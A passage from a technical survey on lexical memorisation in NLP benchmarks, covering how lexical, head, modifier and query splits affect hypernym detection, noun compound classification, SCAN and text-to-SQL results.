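*HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) replaced the yes-or-no label with a grade. At least ten native speakers rated each of 2,616 word pairs (X, Y) from 0 to 10 for the degree to which X is a type of Y. The pair (mammal, animal) received 10.0, (fungus, plant) 4.75 and (plant, animal) 0.13. A system's score is its Spearman correlation with these ratings, which is 1 when it ranks the pairs exactly as people do. People agreed with one another at about 0.85 on the same measure.

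The dataset comes with both a random and a lexical split. The lexical split keeps 57 percent of the pairs, and those pairs are not a representative sample of the full dataset.

| | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1,831 | 1,133 |
| Test pairs | 655 | 269 |
| Verb pairs, share of training set | 17% | 13% |
| Verb pairs, share of test set | 17% | 26% |
| Pairs rated 8 or higher, share of training set | 32% | 37% |
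| Pairs rated 8 or higher, share of test set | 32% | 23% |

On the random split, the training and test sets are similar. On the lexical split, the training set has few verbs and many high ratings, while the test set has twice the share of verbs and far fewer high ratings. This mismatch would lower a trained system's score even if it had memorised no words.

Untrained measures score differently on the two test sets, which confirms that the sets differ. The correlation of a word-frequency measure fell from .299 on the random test set to .199 on the lexical one, while that of a WordNet distance measure rose from .212 to .261. Vulić and colleagues attribute the gains of some similarity-based methods to the lexical set's extra verbs, which those methods handle better. Chance also plays a part, because a correlation of 0.2 on 269 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06.

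They then trained linear regressions on word vectors to predict the ratings and compared them with the plain cosine of the same vectors, which involves no training. Every regression beat the cosine on the random split. On the lexical split, the cosine beat nearly all the ordinary regressions and many ridge regressions, which penalise large weights.

The paper attributes the lower scores on the lexical split to both the smaller training set and the loss of memorised words. There is direct evidence of memorisation in one ridge regression, which rated (mammal, animal) 7.43, (plant, animal) 7.39 and (rib, animal) 7.08, so it had attached a high rating to "animal" and almost ignored the other word. But the small training set must have been a problem too. The regression takes two joined vectors of 300 numbers, so it has 600 weights to set, and the lexical split has fewer than two training pairs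 per weight, against three on the random split. Ridge regression, which copes better with scarce data, beat ordinary regression throughout.

Later results on this split stayed low. Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019), in *Relational Word Embeddings*, reached a correlation of .384 on the part their vocabulary covered, and noted that published results on the random split sometimes exceeded .50.

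### A lexical split that keeps more of the data

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, argue that the large score drops in earlier work may come from small training sets. They compared trained classifiers with untrained measures on four datasets, including BLESS, testing how well each method separated hypernyms from one other relation at a time. They trained the classifiers on 90 percent of the pairs and tested on the other 10 percent. They scored each method by average precision over its 100 highest-ranked pairs, which is 1 when all 100 are true hypernyms. On BLESS, the trained classifiers scored between .995 and 1.

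They then repeated the experiment on a lexical split that discarded only about 30 percent of the pairs and kept the 90-to-10 ratio. They reported that the scores "did not decrease dramatically". Levy and colleagues had discarded half their pairs and divided the rest evenly between training and test data, so their lexical training sets were about 36 percent as large as their random ones. In *Hypernyms under Siege*, the lexical training set was about 70 percent as large as the random one.

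This is the best argument against reading the drop as memorisation, but it has weaknesses. The paper gives no scores for the lexical split. Its measure covers only each method's 100 most confident answers, where a weakened classifier can still do well, and each reported score is the best among many settings. The absolute numbers also weaken the argument about size. BLESS has 1,337 hypernym pairs and 2,943 part–whole pairs, so discarding 30 percent of these and training on 90 percent of the rest leaves about 2,700 training pairs. Across all the BLESS comparisons, the number of training pairs ranges from roughly 2,200 to 5,100. Levy and colleagues had about 3,600 training pairs from BLESS after their lexical split. If 2,700 pairs are enough for a good score, 3,600 should not have been far too few. The easier task and the more lenient measure probably explain part of the difference.

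Another possible reason scores held up, according to Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, is that classifiers learn regions of the vector space rather than individual words. For example, "device" in the BLESS training set and "appliance" in the test set have similar vectors. The dataset by Weeds and colleagues supports this, because no word occurs twice in the same position and the best classifier still scored .873, lower than on BLESS but well above chance.

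Their next experiment shows that this ability is little evidence of having learned the relation. They took the BLESS test set of hypernyms and random nouns and added 139 false pairs made by switching hypernyms, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The trained classifier's score fell from .995 to .575, and it accepted 121 of the 139 false pairs. The best untrained measure, which combines cosine similarity with the degree to which one word's contexts include the other's, rose from .818 to .882. The split was random, so the classifier may have remembered "animal" from training. But Levy and colleagues found nearly the same failure on lexical splits, so the error can occur even when the classifier hasn't seen the word in training.

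Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg found that a classifier that took the scores of many untrained measures as input, instead of word vectors, also did well, but its score dropped sharply when they tested it on a different dataset. A lexical split would not have revealed this, because it removes the words shared between training and test data and keeps everything else about how a dataset was made. The researchers suspect that the available datasets are all somewhat artificial, and that classifiers learn the peculiarities of each one.

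### Is "such as" a memory?

Roller and Erk asked what a linear classifier on two joined word vectors has learned if it can't compare the two words. The weights it applies to the candidate hypernym form a vector, so Roller and Erk looked for the words whose vectors were closest to it. If the classifier had memorised the hypernyms in its training data, those hypernyms should have been among the closest words, but few were. For BLESS, the closest words were "goods", "lifeform", "item", "equipment" and "herbivore".

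They then compared the weights with vectors for contexts, meaning the grammatical slots a word can fill. For BLESS, the closest contexts were all slots before "such as" phrases, including "such as submarine", "such as ship" and "such as seal". For the medical dataset, they also included the slots before "including skin" and "including finger". These phrases are called Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who proposed them as evidence of hypernymy in 1992. Levy and colleagues had seen traces of them, but Roller and Erk found that these patterns dominated the list for dozens of entries. They concluded that the classifier detects words that tend to introduce examples.

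This is not lexical memorisation as defined so far, because the detector works on words that never occurred in training. Roller and Erk built a model that combines several such detectors with the similarity of the two words and a measure of how far the contexts of one include those of the other. They tested it only on words absent from training. Removing the detectors lowered F1 by 13.6 points on BLESS but raised it slightly on the Baroni collection, where true and false pairs contain the same words.

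The evidence against memorisation is less complete than the lists suggest. The weights summarise all the training pairs at once, so their nearest neighbour can be a general word like "item" even if the classifier has fitted "animal" and "vehicle" closely. The BLESS contexts also mention ships, planes and seals, and the dataset covers vehicles, animals and other concrete things, so some of what the classifier learned is tied to the dataset's topics. The detector also still ignores the other word, so it accepts a sofa as an animal. A classifier can therefore pass a lexical split by learning something that transfers to new words, without learning the relation the test is meant to measure.

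### Keeping every test pair

Roller and Erk also changed the way of splitting. They found that scores varied considerably when they redrew a fixed lexical split with a different random seed. This is to be expected when a few hypernyms occur in many pairs. In 90 percent of BLESS, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg counted 1,185 hypernym pairs but only 129 different hypernyms, so the side on which "animal" lands can shift dozens of positive pairs. Roller and Erk's procedure avoids a single draw:

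1. Divide the first words of all pairs into 20 groups.
2. Take one group at a time as the test group, and test on every pair whose first word belongs to it.
3. Train on all pairs that share no word with those test pairs, holding out one more group for validation.

The procedure tests every pair exactly once and permanently discards none. However, the training sets vary greatly in size. If the test group contains "car", then "vehicle" is also a test word, and every training pair containing "vehicle" must be removed.

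Smaller test groups reduce this loss of training data. Gupta and colleagues used them to study instantiation, the relation between an individual and its category, such as Virginia Woolf and "writer". They divided the data into 83 test folds and, for each fold, removed the training pairs that overlapped with it. They chose the number of folds to keep an average of 90 percent of the training data. They then trained the same neural network with and without removing these pairs. The negative pairs were of several kinds, and always answering yes gives a baseline F1 score.

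| Wrong pairs in the data | Overlap removed | Overlap left in | Gap | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed (city – Mumbai) | .96 | .98 | .02 | .67 |
| Two individuals (Mumbai – Vicksburg) | .91 | .99 | .08 | .67 |
| Any wrong category (Mumbai – statesman) | .82 | .90 | .08 | .67 |
| Similar wrong category (Mumbai – residential area) | .69 | .83 | .14 | .67 |
| Reversed, individuals and any category | .76 | .89 | .13 | .40 |
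| Reversed, individuals and similar category | .63 | .81 | .18 | .40 |

Only a tenth of the training data is missing, so the smaller training set can explain little of the 18-point gap. This makes the study better evidence than a fixed split that loses half the pairs or more. The unfiltered score can also overstate what the network has learned. With similar wrong categories, the network scores .83 unfiltered but is barely above the always-yes rule without shared words.

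It is less clear that lexical memorisation explains the gap. When false pairs match individuals with the wrong categories, words like "writer" occur in both true and false pairs, so the word alone is a poor guide to the label. To benefit from having seen "scientist", the network has to connect the word with a kind of individual, learning from Einstein and applying the result to Mendel. Gupta and colleagues accept that some of the difference may come from this sort of learning. People would call this knowing what a scientist is, and removing the overlap prevents it along with the shortcuts.

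### Controls for a fair comparison

The checks below separate the loss of shared words from the other effects of a lexical split.

- **Training size.** Train on a random split cut to the size of the lexical training set. *RankAlign* (2025), a study of consistency in language models, comes close to this with 3,000 training pairs in its random split, 3,013 in a split without shared hypernyms and 2,676 in one without any shared words. For the last of these it used an algorithm that divides the network of word pairs where it has the fewest connections, which kept 3,095 of about 4,000 pairs. Such a division tends to put different topics on different sides, so it can make the test harder in its own way.
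- **The mix of test items.** Match the share of positive pairs, the parts of speech and the relations, or at least report them. The negatives matter even when no words are shared. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015), the precision of a standard classifier fell quickly as the test set received more random word pairs. It held up much better when training had included random pairs as negatives.
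- **Word frequency.** Compare how common the test words are. In a sample of the true pairs that HypeNET missed, 36 percent contained a rare word, and in 80 percent the two words had occurred together fewer than 25 times. A split that leaves rarer words in the test set will lower scores for this reason alone.
- **An untrained measure.** Run one on both test sets, as with SLQS, to see whether the new test set is harder for a method that has nothing to forget.
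- **Validation and repetition.** Give the validation set its own vocabulary, and repeat the split with several random seeds.

The cleanest version of the size control keeps the test pairs fixed and changes only the training data. The evaluator takes one of the small test folds and trains the classifier three times: on all the remaining pairs, on the pairs left after removing those that share a word with the fold, and on the pairs left after removing the same number at random, with the same share of positives. In an invented example, the scores are .85, .67 and .82. Having less data lowers the score by .03, and losing the shared words lowers it by another .15. To find out how much of the .15 is lexical memorisation, the evaluator still has to train a single-word baseline on the third set. If the baseline scores .80, memory of single words could account for nearly all of the .15. If it does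 no better than the always-yes rule, the classifier was using the shared words for more than memorisation.

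## Noun compounds with shared heads or modifiers (2016–2018)

In hypernym detection, the second word of a pair was often enough to predict the label, because pairs ending in words like "animal" were nearly always positive examples. In noun compound classification, either the head or the modifier might be enough to predict the label, and a classifier must choose among dozens of relations instead of two labels. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers measured how much classifiers gained from having seen the head, the modifier or both during training.

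### The Tratz collection

Most of these experiments use the later version of Tratz and Hovy's collection, which Stephen Tratz published in 2011 and which has 19,158 compounds. Each compound is labeled with one of 37 fine-grained relations, which are grouped into 12 coarse relations. For example, "property deal", "cancer expert" and "security fear" have three different fine labels but share the coarse label TOPICAL. The fine relation OBJECTIVE ("leaf blower") covers 17.1 percent of the compounds, while VARIETY&GENUS OF ("plant species") covers 0.1 percent, or about 20.

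Results on the earlier version already hinted that a classifier could do the task one word at a time. Tratz and Hovy got 79.3 percent right in ten-fold cross-validation with a classifier that takes thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether WordNet lists the modifier as a substance. They also trained it on one type of feature at a time:

- the WordNet hypernyms of each word gave 75.3 percent;
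- the words in each word's WordNet definition gave 74.1 percent;
- three-word web phrases containing both words gave 57.1 percent;
- the hypernyms that the two words have in common gave 25.0 percent.

As in hypernym detection, the classifier is linear, so it cannot compare the two words when its features describe each one separately. It still came within four points of the full system, so the task seemed to depend little on how the words combine. This does not yet prove memorisation, because hypernyms also provide information about words the classifier has never seen.

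### Composed vectors against joined vectors

Dima hoped to improve on this with composition models, functions that take the vectors of two words and return a vector for the phrase. To train one, she joined each compound in a corpus of nine billion words into a single token, so that "dress code" became "dress_code" and got its own vector. She then fitted the function so that its output for "dress" and "code" came as close as possible to that vector.

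She used two such functions. The full additive model computes Au + Bv, where u and v are the word vectors and A and B are learned weight matrices. The matrix model joins u and v end to end, multiplies the combined vector by a single matrix, adds a constant and squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Both worked fairly well. For half of the test compounds, the vector learned from the corpus was among the five nearest to the composed vector, out of 34,866 candidates.

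Dima expected that learning to compose first would help a network classify relations. She compared this approach with a basic network that joins the two word vectors and learns only from the relation labels. In each comparison, she gave the basic network a similar number of weights so that size would not decide the result. The table shows accuracy on the Tratz collection in ten-fold cross-validation.

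| Input built with composition models | Accuracy | Basic network of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Composed vector only (matrix model) | 74.22% | 78.57% |
| Matrix model, adjusted during relation training | 78.05% | 78.57% |
| Both models, adjusted during relation training | 78.92% | 78.88% |
| Two word vectors plus one composed vector (matrix model) | 79.06% | 79.03% |
| Two word vectors plus both composed vectors | 79.16% | 79.36% |

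Composition did not help when the classifier also had the individual words as input, and using a composed vector alone lowered the score by more than four points. The 0.2-point gap in the last row is 38 of 19,158 compounds. On a smaller collection of 1,443 compounds with six relations, the best composed input scored 61.12 percent and the basic network of similar size scored 59.60 percent, a difference of only 22 compounds. By contrast, *Composition Models for the Representation and Semantic Interpretation of Nominal Compounds* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, reports that composed vectors were the best input for classifying relations when words and compounds had vectors of the same length, though composition discarded some information about the modifier.

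Equal scores do not prove that the networks were memorising, because the basic network has a non-linear layer and could in principle have learned how the two words interact. Dima never tested on unseen words, so her case for memorisation rests on the errors. Her two best classifiers struggled with the same relations, and in cases such as "user guide" both assigned the majority label of one of the words.

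### Diversity ratios

To find out how widely this happened, Dima computed two numbers for each relation:

modifier ratio = distinct modifiers / compounds with that relation

head ratio = distinct heads / compounds with that relation

A ratio near 1 means that almost every compound has a different head or modifier, and a ratio near 0 means that a few words are repeated across many compounds. ADJ-LIKE NOUN, the relation in "core activity", has 7 modifiers for 254 compounds, a modifier ratio of 0.03. Each modifier occurs in 36 compounds on average, so the training folds will usually contain dozens of compounds with the same first word and label as a test compound. AMOUNT-OF ("traffic volume") has 15 heads for 168 compounds, a head ratio of 0.09.

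Most relations with a low ratio for either word also had low error rates. The classifiers had error rates under 10 percent on ADJ-LIKE NOUN, AMOUNT-OF, MEASURE ("hour meeting"), TIME-OF2 ("birth date") and TOPIC OF EXPERT ("policy expert"). Larger relations with varied words, such as PURPOSE and WHOLE+PART OR MEMBER OF ("robot arm"), had error rates of 40 to 60 percent. Dima considers these higher rates a more realistic estimate of what the classifiers can do.

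The ratios are suggestive, but a correlation with error rates can have other causes. A relation may have few modifiers because of what it means. MEASURE, for example, needs a unit as its first word, and English has a limited number of units. *A Systematic Comparison of English Noun Compound Representations* reports an average F1 of 71.25 (out of 100) on MEASURE against 2.18 on PARTIAL ATTRIBUTE TRANSFER ("bullet train"), and explains that recognising the unit is often enough. Someone who labels "hour ride" as MEASURE because an hour is a unit has used only one of the two words, but has still understood the compound.

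The ratio also doesn't measure whether a word occurs in only one relation. Seven modifiers that occur in 254 ADJ-LIKE NOUN compounds and nowhere else predict that relation perfectly, but they would predict it poorly if they also occurred in 500 compounds with other labels. Classifiers can also reach a low error rate when few words repeat. PERSONAL NAME ("Ronald Reagan") has a ratio of 0.96 for both positions, yet the classifiers made few errors on it, probably because the vectors of first names resemble one another, as do those of surnames.

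### Splitting by head, by modifier or by both

Shwartz and Waterson ran the missing test. They divided the Tratz collection in four ways:

- The random split puts 75 percent of the compounds in training, 5 percent in validation and 20 percent in the test set.
- The head split gives each set its own heads. If "travel guide" is in training, "fishing guide" cannot be in the test set, but "travel agent" can.
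- The modifier split gives each set its own modifiers, so "travel agent" has to stay with "travel guide", while "fishing guide" is free to go elsewhere.
- The full lexical split follows Levy and colleagues, with a separate vocabulary for each of the three sets.

| Split | Training | Validation | Test | Compounds kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14,369 | 958 | 3,831 | 100% |
| Head | 9,185 | 5,819 | 4,154 | 100% |
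| Modifier | 9,783 | 5,400 | 3,975 | 100% |
| Full lexical | 4,730 | 1,614 | 869 | 38% |

Head and modifier splits discard no compounds, because each compound can be assigned to a set by its head or its modifier. Their training sets are still about a third smaller than the random split's, because their validation and test sets take a larger share of the data. The full lexical split has a third as much training data as the random split and fewer than 900 test compounds.

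### How paraphrase paths work

Alongside the existing classifiers, Shwartz and Waterson tested a system that adapts HypeNET to compounds. A steel knife may be described elsewhere as a knife "made of steel", which states the relation that the compound leaves implicit. Like HypeNET, the system collects the dependency paths that link the two nouns in text, such as "[head] made of [modifier]", and averages their vectors. It searches news text as well as Wikipedia, and it learns by predicting the compound's relation from each path separately. The classifier receives the average either alone or joined to the two nouns' word vectors.

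The paths the network learned to associate with a relation included "[head] produce [modifier]", which fits "food producer", and "[head] held Saturday [modifier]", which fits "afternoon meeting".

These paths can help with new words because the evidence is in the text between the nouns. If "paper cup" is in the training set and "steel knife" is in the test set, the compounds share no word, but text about each may contain "made of". The classifier can then use what it learned about that path from "paper cup" to interpret "steel knife". The system still has some exposure to the test words, because it needs sentences that contain both "steel" and "knife", and the split does not remove those from Wikipedia.

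Paths fail when nobody writes down how the two nouns are related. Writers have little reason to write "a train as fast as a bullet" except to explain "bullet train", and no phrase linking "soap" to "opera" would explain "soap opera". Paths can also be misleading. *Paraphrase to Explicate*, which describes a related system, traces some errors to fragments taken from longer sentences. For example, a sentence about rinsing the oil from a baby's head can yield "oil from baby".

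### What the four splits show

The table gives F1 on the 37 fine relations. The single-word baseline predicts the relation that the test compound's head, or its modifier, has most often in the training data, and guesses a relation at random if that word is not in the training data. Where both the head and modifier versions were possible, the table shows the better one.

| Method | Random | Head split | Modifier split | Full lexical split |
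|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word baseline | .319 | .222 | .292 | .066 |
| Two word vectors joined | .692 | .458 | .574 | .363 |
| Dima's best model | .725 | .450 | .607 | .334 |
| Paths only | .538 | .448 | .472 | .423 |
| Paths and word vectors | .714 | .510 | .613 | .421 |

The ranking depends on the split. Dima's best model is first on the random split but last among the trained systems on the full lexical split. The paths-only model moves from last among the trained systems to first, .002 ahead of the version that also uses word vectors. Adding word vectors to the paths raised F1 by .176 on the random split but did not raise it on the full lexical split, so the vectors helped only with words that appeared in the training data. The same pattern had appeared with HypeNET on hypernyms, but it was weaker.

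The score of Dima's best model fell by .275 when the training and test data shared no heads and by .118 when they shared no modifiers. For the classifier on joined word vectors, the drops were .234 and .118. The two training sets differ by only 6 percent in size, so a smaller training set cannot explain why the drop was about twice as large on the head split. The baseline also scores lower on the head split, where it can use only the modifier (.222), than on the modifier split, where it can use only the head (.292).

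This finding applies to classifiers and these 37 labels, and people may work differently. According to *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026), the psychologists Gagné and Shoben proposed in 1997 that readers rely on the relation most frequent for the modifier, the first word. The choice of labels may also make the head more informative. OBJECTIVE, the largest relation, covers many compounds whose head comes from a verb, such as "leaf blower", and such heads reveal a good deal about what role the modifier can play.

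Shwartz and Waterson's results do not show how much of the fall to .334 on the full lexical split comes from lost memory and how much from having 4,730 training compounds instead of 14,369. Dima's best model loses .275 on the head split and .118 on the modifier split, which add up to .393, close to its loss of .391 on the full lexical split. But the lost training data adds up in nearly the same way. The head split removes 5,184 training compounds and the modifier split 4,586, for a total of 9,770, while the full lexical split removes 9,639. The additive pattern therefore fits either explanation. A random split cut to matching size would have separated them, but Shwartz and Waterson did not run one.

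The paths-only model gives a rough check on how much of the drop has causes other than memorization. It never receives the two constituents, so it cannot memorize them, yet it still lost .115 between the random and the full lexical split. Less training data, a different set of test compounds or both must account for that loss. If the classifier on joined word vectors lost as much from these causes, they would explain about a third of its .329 drop. That assumption is doubtful, because two models rarely need the same amount of data, but the comparison suggests that these causes are not negligible.

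Memorising one word's majority label scores .319 on the random split of the compounds, less than half of the .69 to .73 that the better classifiers reach. A rule such as "guide means TOPIC" therefore cannot account for all of the classifiers' performance. On the BLESS hypernym pairs, by contrast, knowing only the second word was enough to score .960.

The rest of the accuracy does not necessarily come from understanding how the words relate, because a classifier can memorise both words and add up what it remembers. Suppose, in an invented training set, that "guide" occurs six times as TOPIC and four times as USER-RECIPIENT, and that "voter" occurs twice, both times as USER-RECIPIENT. For the new compound "voter guide", the baseline that looks at heads wrongly predicts TOPIC. A rule that adds the shares for both words gives TOPIC 0.6 + 0 and USER-RECIPIENT 0.4 + 1, so it gets the right label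 without using any information about what voters do with guides. Tratz and Hovy's 75.3 percent from separate hypernym features suggests that adding up evidence from each word can work well. A baseline that uses the label counts of both words at once would settle the matter, but Shwartz and Waterson's comparison does not include one.

### Does the drop depend on the type of classifier?

Non-neural classifiers can also do much worse on new words. *Paraphrase to Explicate* reports results on the same random and full lexical splits for a re-implementation of Tratz and Hovy's classifier, which uses WordNet and a thesaurus. Its F1 fell from .739 on the random split, the highest score there, to .340 on the full lexical split. Although hand-built dictionaries describe new words as thoroughly as old ones, the classifier seems to have learned weights for the dictionary features of the particular words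 it saw in training. The smaller training set must also have lowered its score.

Giving the classifier only the compound's vector, without the separate words, does not prevent inflated scores either. *A Systematic Comparison of English Noun Compound Representations* tested 315 models this way, covering seven methods of building a compound's vector and many sets of word vectors. Vectors from the full additive model averaged 53.5 on the random split and 28.8 on the full lexical split. The best score of any model fell from 63.9 to 38.1. These scores exclude names, titles and idiomatic compounds, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

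The neighbours of the composed vectors help explain this. For the rare compound "syndicate representative", the nearest vectors included "deputy representative", "student representative" and "worker representative". Among the 100 most frequent test compounds, 32 to 43 percent of the neighbours under the simpler composition functions were either one of the compound's own words or another compound that shared a word with it. A classifier can therefore still easily recognise the head from the composed vector and attach a label to it.

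The same shortcut appeared when the task was to predict properties of things, such as whether a cheese wheel is round. The best classifiers made false positives mostly when several positive training examples shared a word with the compound. For example, they predicted that tomato soup is round and that a kidney stone is a weapon.

The drop was no smaller with only the 12 coarse relations as labels. Dima's best model fell from .775 to .372, and the model with paths and word vectors fell from .736 to .475.

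### Labels that a consistent system gets wrong

The labels make the lexical scores hard to interpret. Shwartz and Waterson took the 3,091 of 3,831 test compounds in the random split that had their own vectors and looked up the ten most similar compounds for each. Only 27.61 percent had neighbours that mostly shared their label. The labels for "majority party" and "minority party" differ (EQUATIVE and WHOLE+PART OR MEMBER OF), as do those for "enforcement director" and "enforcement chief" (OBJECTIVE and PERFORM&ENGAGE IN). They attribute the mismatches to inconsistent annotation rather than poor vectors.

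Suppose annotators usually labelled "chief" and "director" compounds differently, and a head split puts "chief" in training and "director" in the test set. A classifier that consistently treats the two jobs alike will then get "enforcement director" wrong. On a random split, it could have learned from other "director" compounds in training how the annotators usually labelled that word. Some of the drop in accuracy on a lexical split therefore comes from losing knowledge of the annotators' habits. Relying on that knowledge is also memorisation, but losing it is little evidence of whether the classifier can interpret compounds.

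People generally disagree about such labels. *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* cites a 2018 experiment in which participants chose among 16 relations for 600 English compounds. All participants chose the same relation for only two of the compounds, and the median compound received more than five different relations. With this much disagreement, no one could expect a perfect F1 on 37 labels, so a score of .43 is closer to the best anyone could expect than it is to perfect.

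The 2026 study also bears on whether shared words are a flaw in the test. It explores the idea that people interpret a new compound by analogy with similar ones they know, rather than by applying one general function that combines any two words. If so, using "travel guide" to interpret "fishing guide" is close to what a human reader does, and a full lexical split removes evidence that people normally have. That split would still fairly test how a system handles words that are new to it.

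### One test set, divided by what the classifier has seen

These splits all change the training data, the test data or both. In *Transfer and Multi-Task Learning for Noun-Noun Compound Interpretation*, Fares, Oepen and Velldal (2018) instead kept one training set of 6,932 compounds and one test set of 1,759, and grouped the test compounds by whether their words had appeared in training.

Each compound in their data has two labels from different linguistic traditions. One comes from NomBank, whose most common label, ARG1, roughly means the thing acted on. The other comes from the Prague Czech-English Dependency Treebank (PCEDT), whose most common label, RSTR, marks a modifier without specifying its role further. Fares and colleagues trained a small neural network on the vectors of each compound's two words, once for each set of labels. The table shows the share of compounds it mislabeled.

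| Test compounds | Number | NomBank errors | PCEDT errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,759 | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Left word unseen | 351 | 27.9% | 45.0% |
| Right word unseen | 286 | 39.5% | 47.6% |
| Both words unseen | 72 | 50.0% | 41.7% |

The 72 compounds in the last row also count towards the two rows above it. Removing them gives a cleaner comparison for NomBank:

- both words seen, 19.6 percent errors (234 of 1,194);
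- only the left word new, 22.2 percent (62 of 279);
- only the right word new, 36.0 percent (77 of 214).

A new left word made almost no difference, but a new right word added 16 points. The right word is normally the head, so this agrees with the results from the head and modifier splits. In this comparison, the training set is the same for every row.

PCEDT shows no comparable effect. The network made 30 errors on the 72 compounds, close to the 32 that its overall error rate predicts. But with so few compounds, chance alone can move the error rate by 11 or 12 points in either direction, so a true rate of 50 percent would not be surprising. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the NomBank figure, where the network made 36 errors and its overall rate predicts 17.

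The dominant labels matter more. In the NomBank test set, 1,282 of the 1,759 compounds are ARG1, so always answering ARG1 gives an error rate of 27.1 percent, less than four points above the network's 23.3 percent. In PCEDT, 52.2 percent of the training compounds are RSTR. If the test set has the same share, always answering RSTR would give an error rate of about 48 percent, again about four points above the network's 44.0 percent. A network with so small a lead over a constant answer gains little from memorizing words, which may be why new words did not hurt it on PCEDT.

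When such a network is given a compound of two new words, it can fall back on the dominant label, and its error rate then depends on how many such compounds have that label. Fares and colleagues found signs of this. Most of the compounds with new words that every version of the network got wrong had some other label, and the ones it got right had the most frequent labels. Part of the 50 percent error rate on NomBank may therefore reflect an unusual mix of labels among the 72 compounds.

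The same caution applies to their remedy, multi-task learning, in which one network learns both sets of labels at once, in this case with shared word vectors. This cut the NomBank errors on the 72 compounds from 50.0 to 38.9 percent. The difference is eight compounds, seven of them ARG1, so it may not reflect better generalisation to new words.

Fares and colleagues also calculated, for each relation, the share of words that occurred only with that relation in training, which the diversity ratios did not measure. NomBank relations have more of these exclusive words than PCEDT relations, so NomBank is easier for a system that only memorises.

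In PCEDT, the relation AIM (purpose) has 116 training compounds and TWHEN (time) has 59, yet the networks learned TWHEN and no version predicted AIM. In AIM compounds, 78 percent of the left words and 73 percent of the right words also occur in RSTR compounds, so remembering which relations a word appeared with would almost never lead a network to predict AIM. Words in TWHEN compounds are much more often exclusive to that relation, so the networks could learn it from about half as many examples.

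Fares and colleagues concluded that their networks rely on lexical memorisation, which they consider the most likely explanation for the relatively high scores on time relations in both sets of labels. They also found that the networks made correct predictions for some compounds where memorisation was impossible.

When one test set is sorted by whether its words appeared in training, the words missing from the 6,932 training compounds are likely to be rarer than the others. Rare words tend to have poorer vectors, so errors could rise on them even if the network memorised nothing. A head split avoids this problem by choosing the held-out heads at random, regardless of frequency, but it shrinks the training set. Under both methods, an unseen head does more harm than an unseen modifier. Because the methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

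## Benchmarks that share the words and separate the combinations (2018–2021)

In a combination split, unlike a lexical split, every test word also appears in the training data, and only the combinations are new. A single word memorized in training can still be enough to predict the label, as "guide" was for "fishing guide".

The benchmarks in this section block that shortcut by asking for a whole output, such as a series of actions or a database query, to which every word contributes. A system that knows only what "twice" means cannot carry out "jump twice". But a system can also memorize pieces larger than single words, including patterns that recur in training with different words filled in. What the score measures depends largely on how many of those pieces the split leaves in the training data.

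### SCAN: "jump" on its own

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions it calls for. The commands use 13 words and the outputs use six actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The rules have no exceptions, so anyone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice".

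They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations on each of four splits.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of the commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
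| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with very little data. A network trained on 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent of the rest right, and one trained on 2 percent got about 54 percent. Most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and Lake and Baroni found that every shorter command in the test set had also occurred in the 2 percent training set, eight times on average. For these commands, the network only had to join two familiar halves. This is the same kind of overlap as the shared head "guide", but with larger pieces.

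The contrast between "jump" and "turn left" comes from the outputs. In each split, the network saw its command only on its own during training. But the action LTURN also appears in the outputs for other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), so the network saw it in many contexts, whereas the action JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

The network's internal representations fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni measured the cosine similarity between its vectors for different commands. The closest command to "run" was "look", at .73, but the closest to "jump" was "run", at only .15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so its training on "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

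Lack of practice with the word does not explain the failure, since "jump" made up about 10 percent of all training presentations. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training set gradually raised the network's accuracy on the remaining ones, to 38.3 percent with eight added, 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. Lake and Baroni expected a system that had learned the rule to need no such examples. They also conceded that the original split may give a network too little information, because nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

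A follow-up by Loula and colleagues, summarised in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), avoids this objection by testing only familiar words in new arrangements. For example, "jump", "around" and "right" all occur in longer training commands, but "jump around right" does not. The networks did considerably better, though Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) makes the opposite objection to SCAN, that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

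### Splitting by question or by query

In text-to-SQL, a system turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The usual split put each question-query pair in either the training set or the test set. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many differently worded questions need the same query, or the same query with a different name in it. For example, "Which states border Texas?" and "Which states border Massachusetts?" use the same query template, with a slot for the state.

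To show how well a system could score by memorizing templates, they built a baseline that picks a template from the training set and fills its slots with words from the question. It serves the same purpose as the single-word baseline for noun compounds, since it cannot write a query whose template it has not seen. They then proposed a query split, in which they replaced names with placeholders, grouped the queries that became identical, and assigned each group, with all its questions, to one side of the split.

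The table shows the percentage of correct queries for the baseline and for a recurrent network that can copy words from the question into the query. The baseline scores 0 on every query split.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline, question split | Network, question split | Network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
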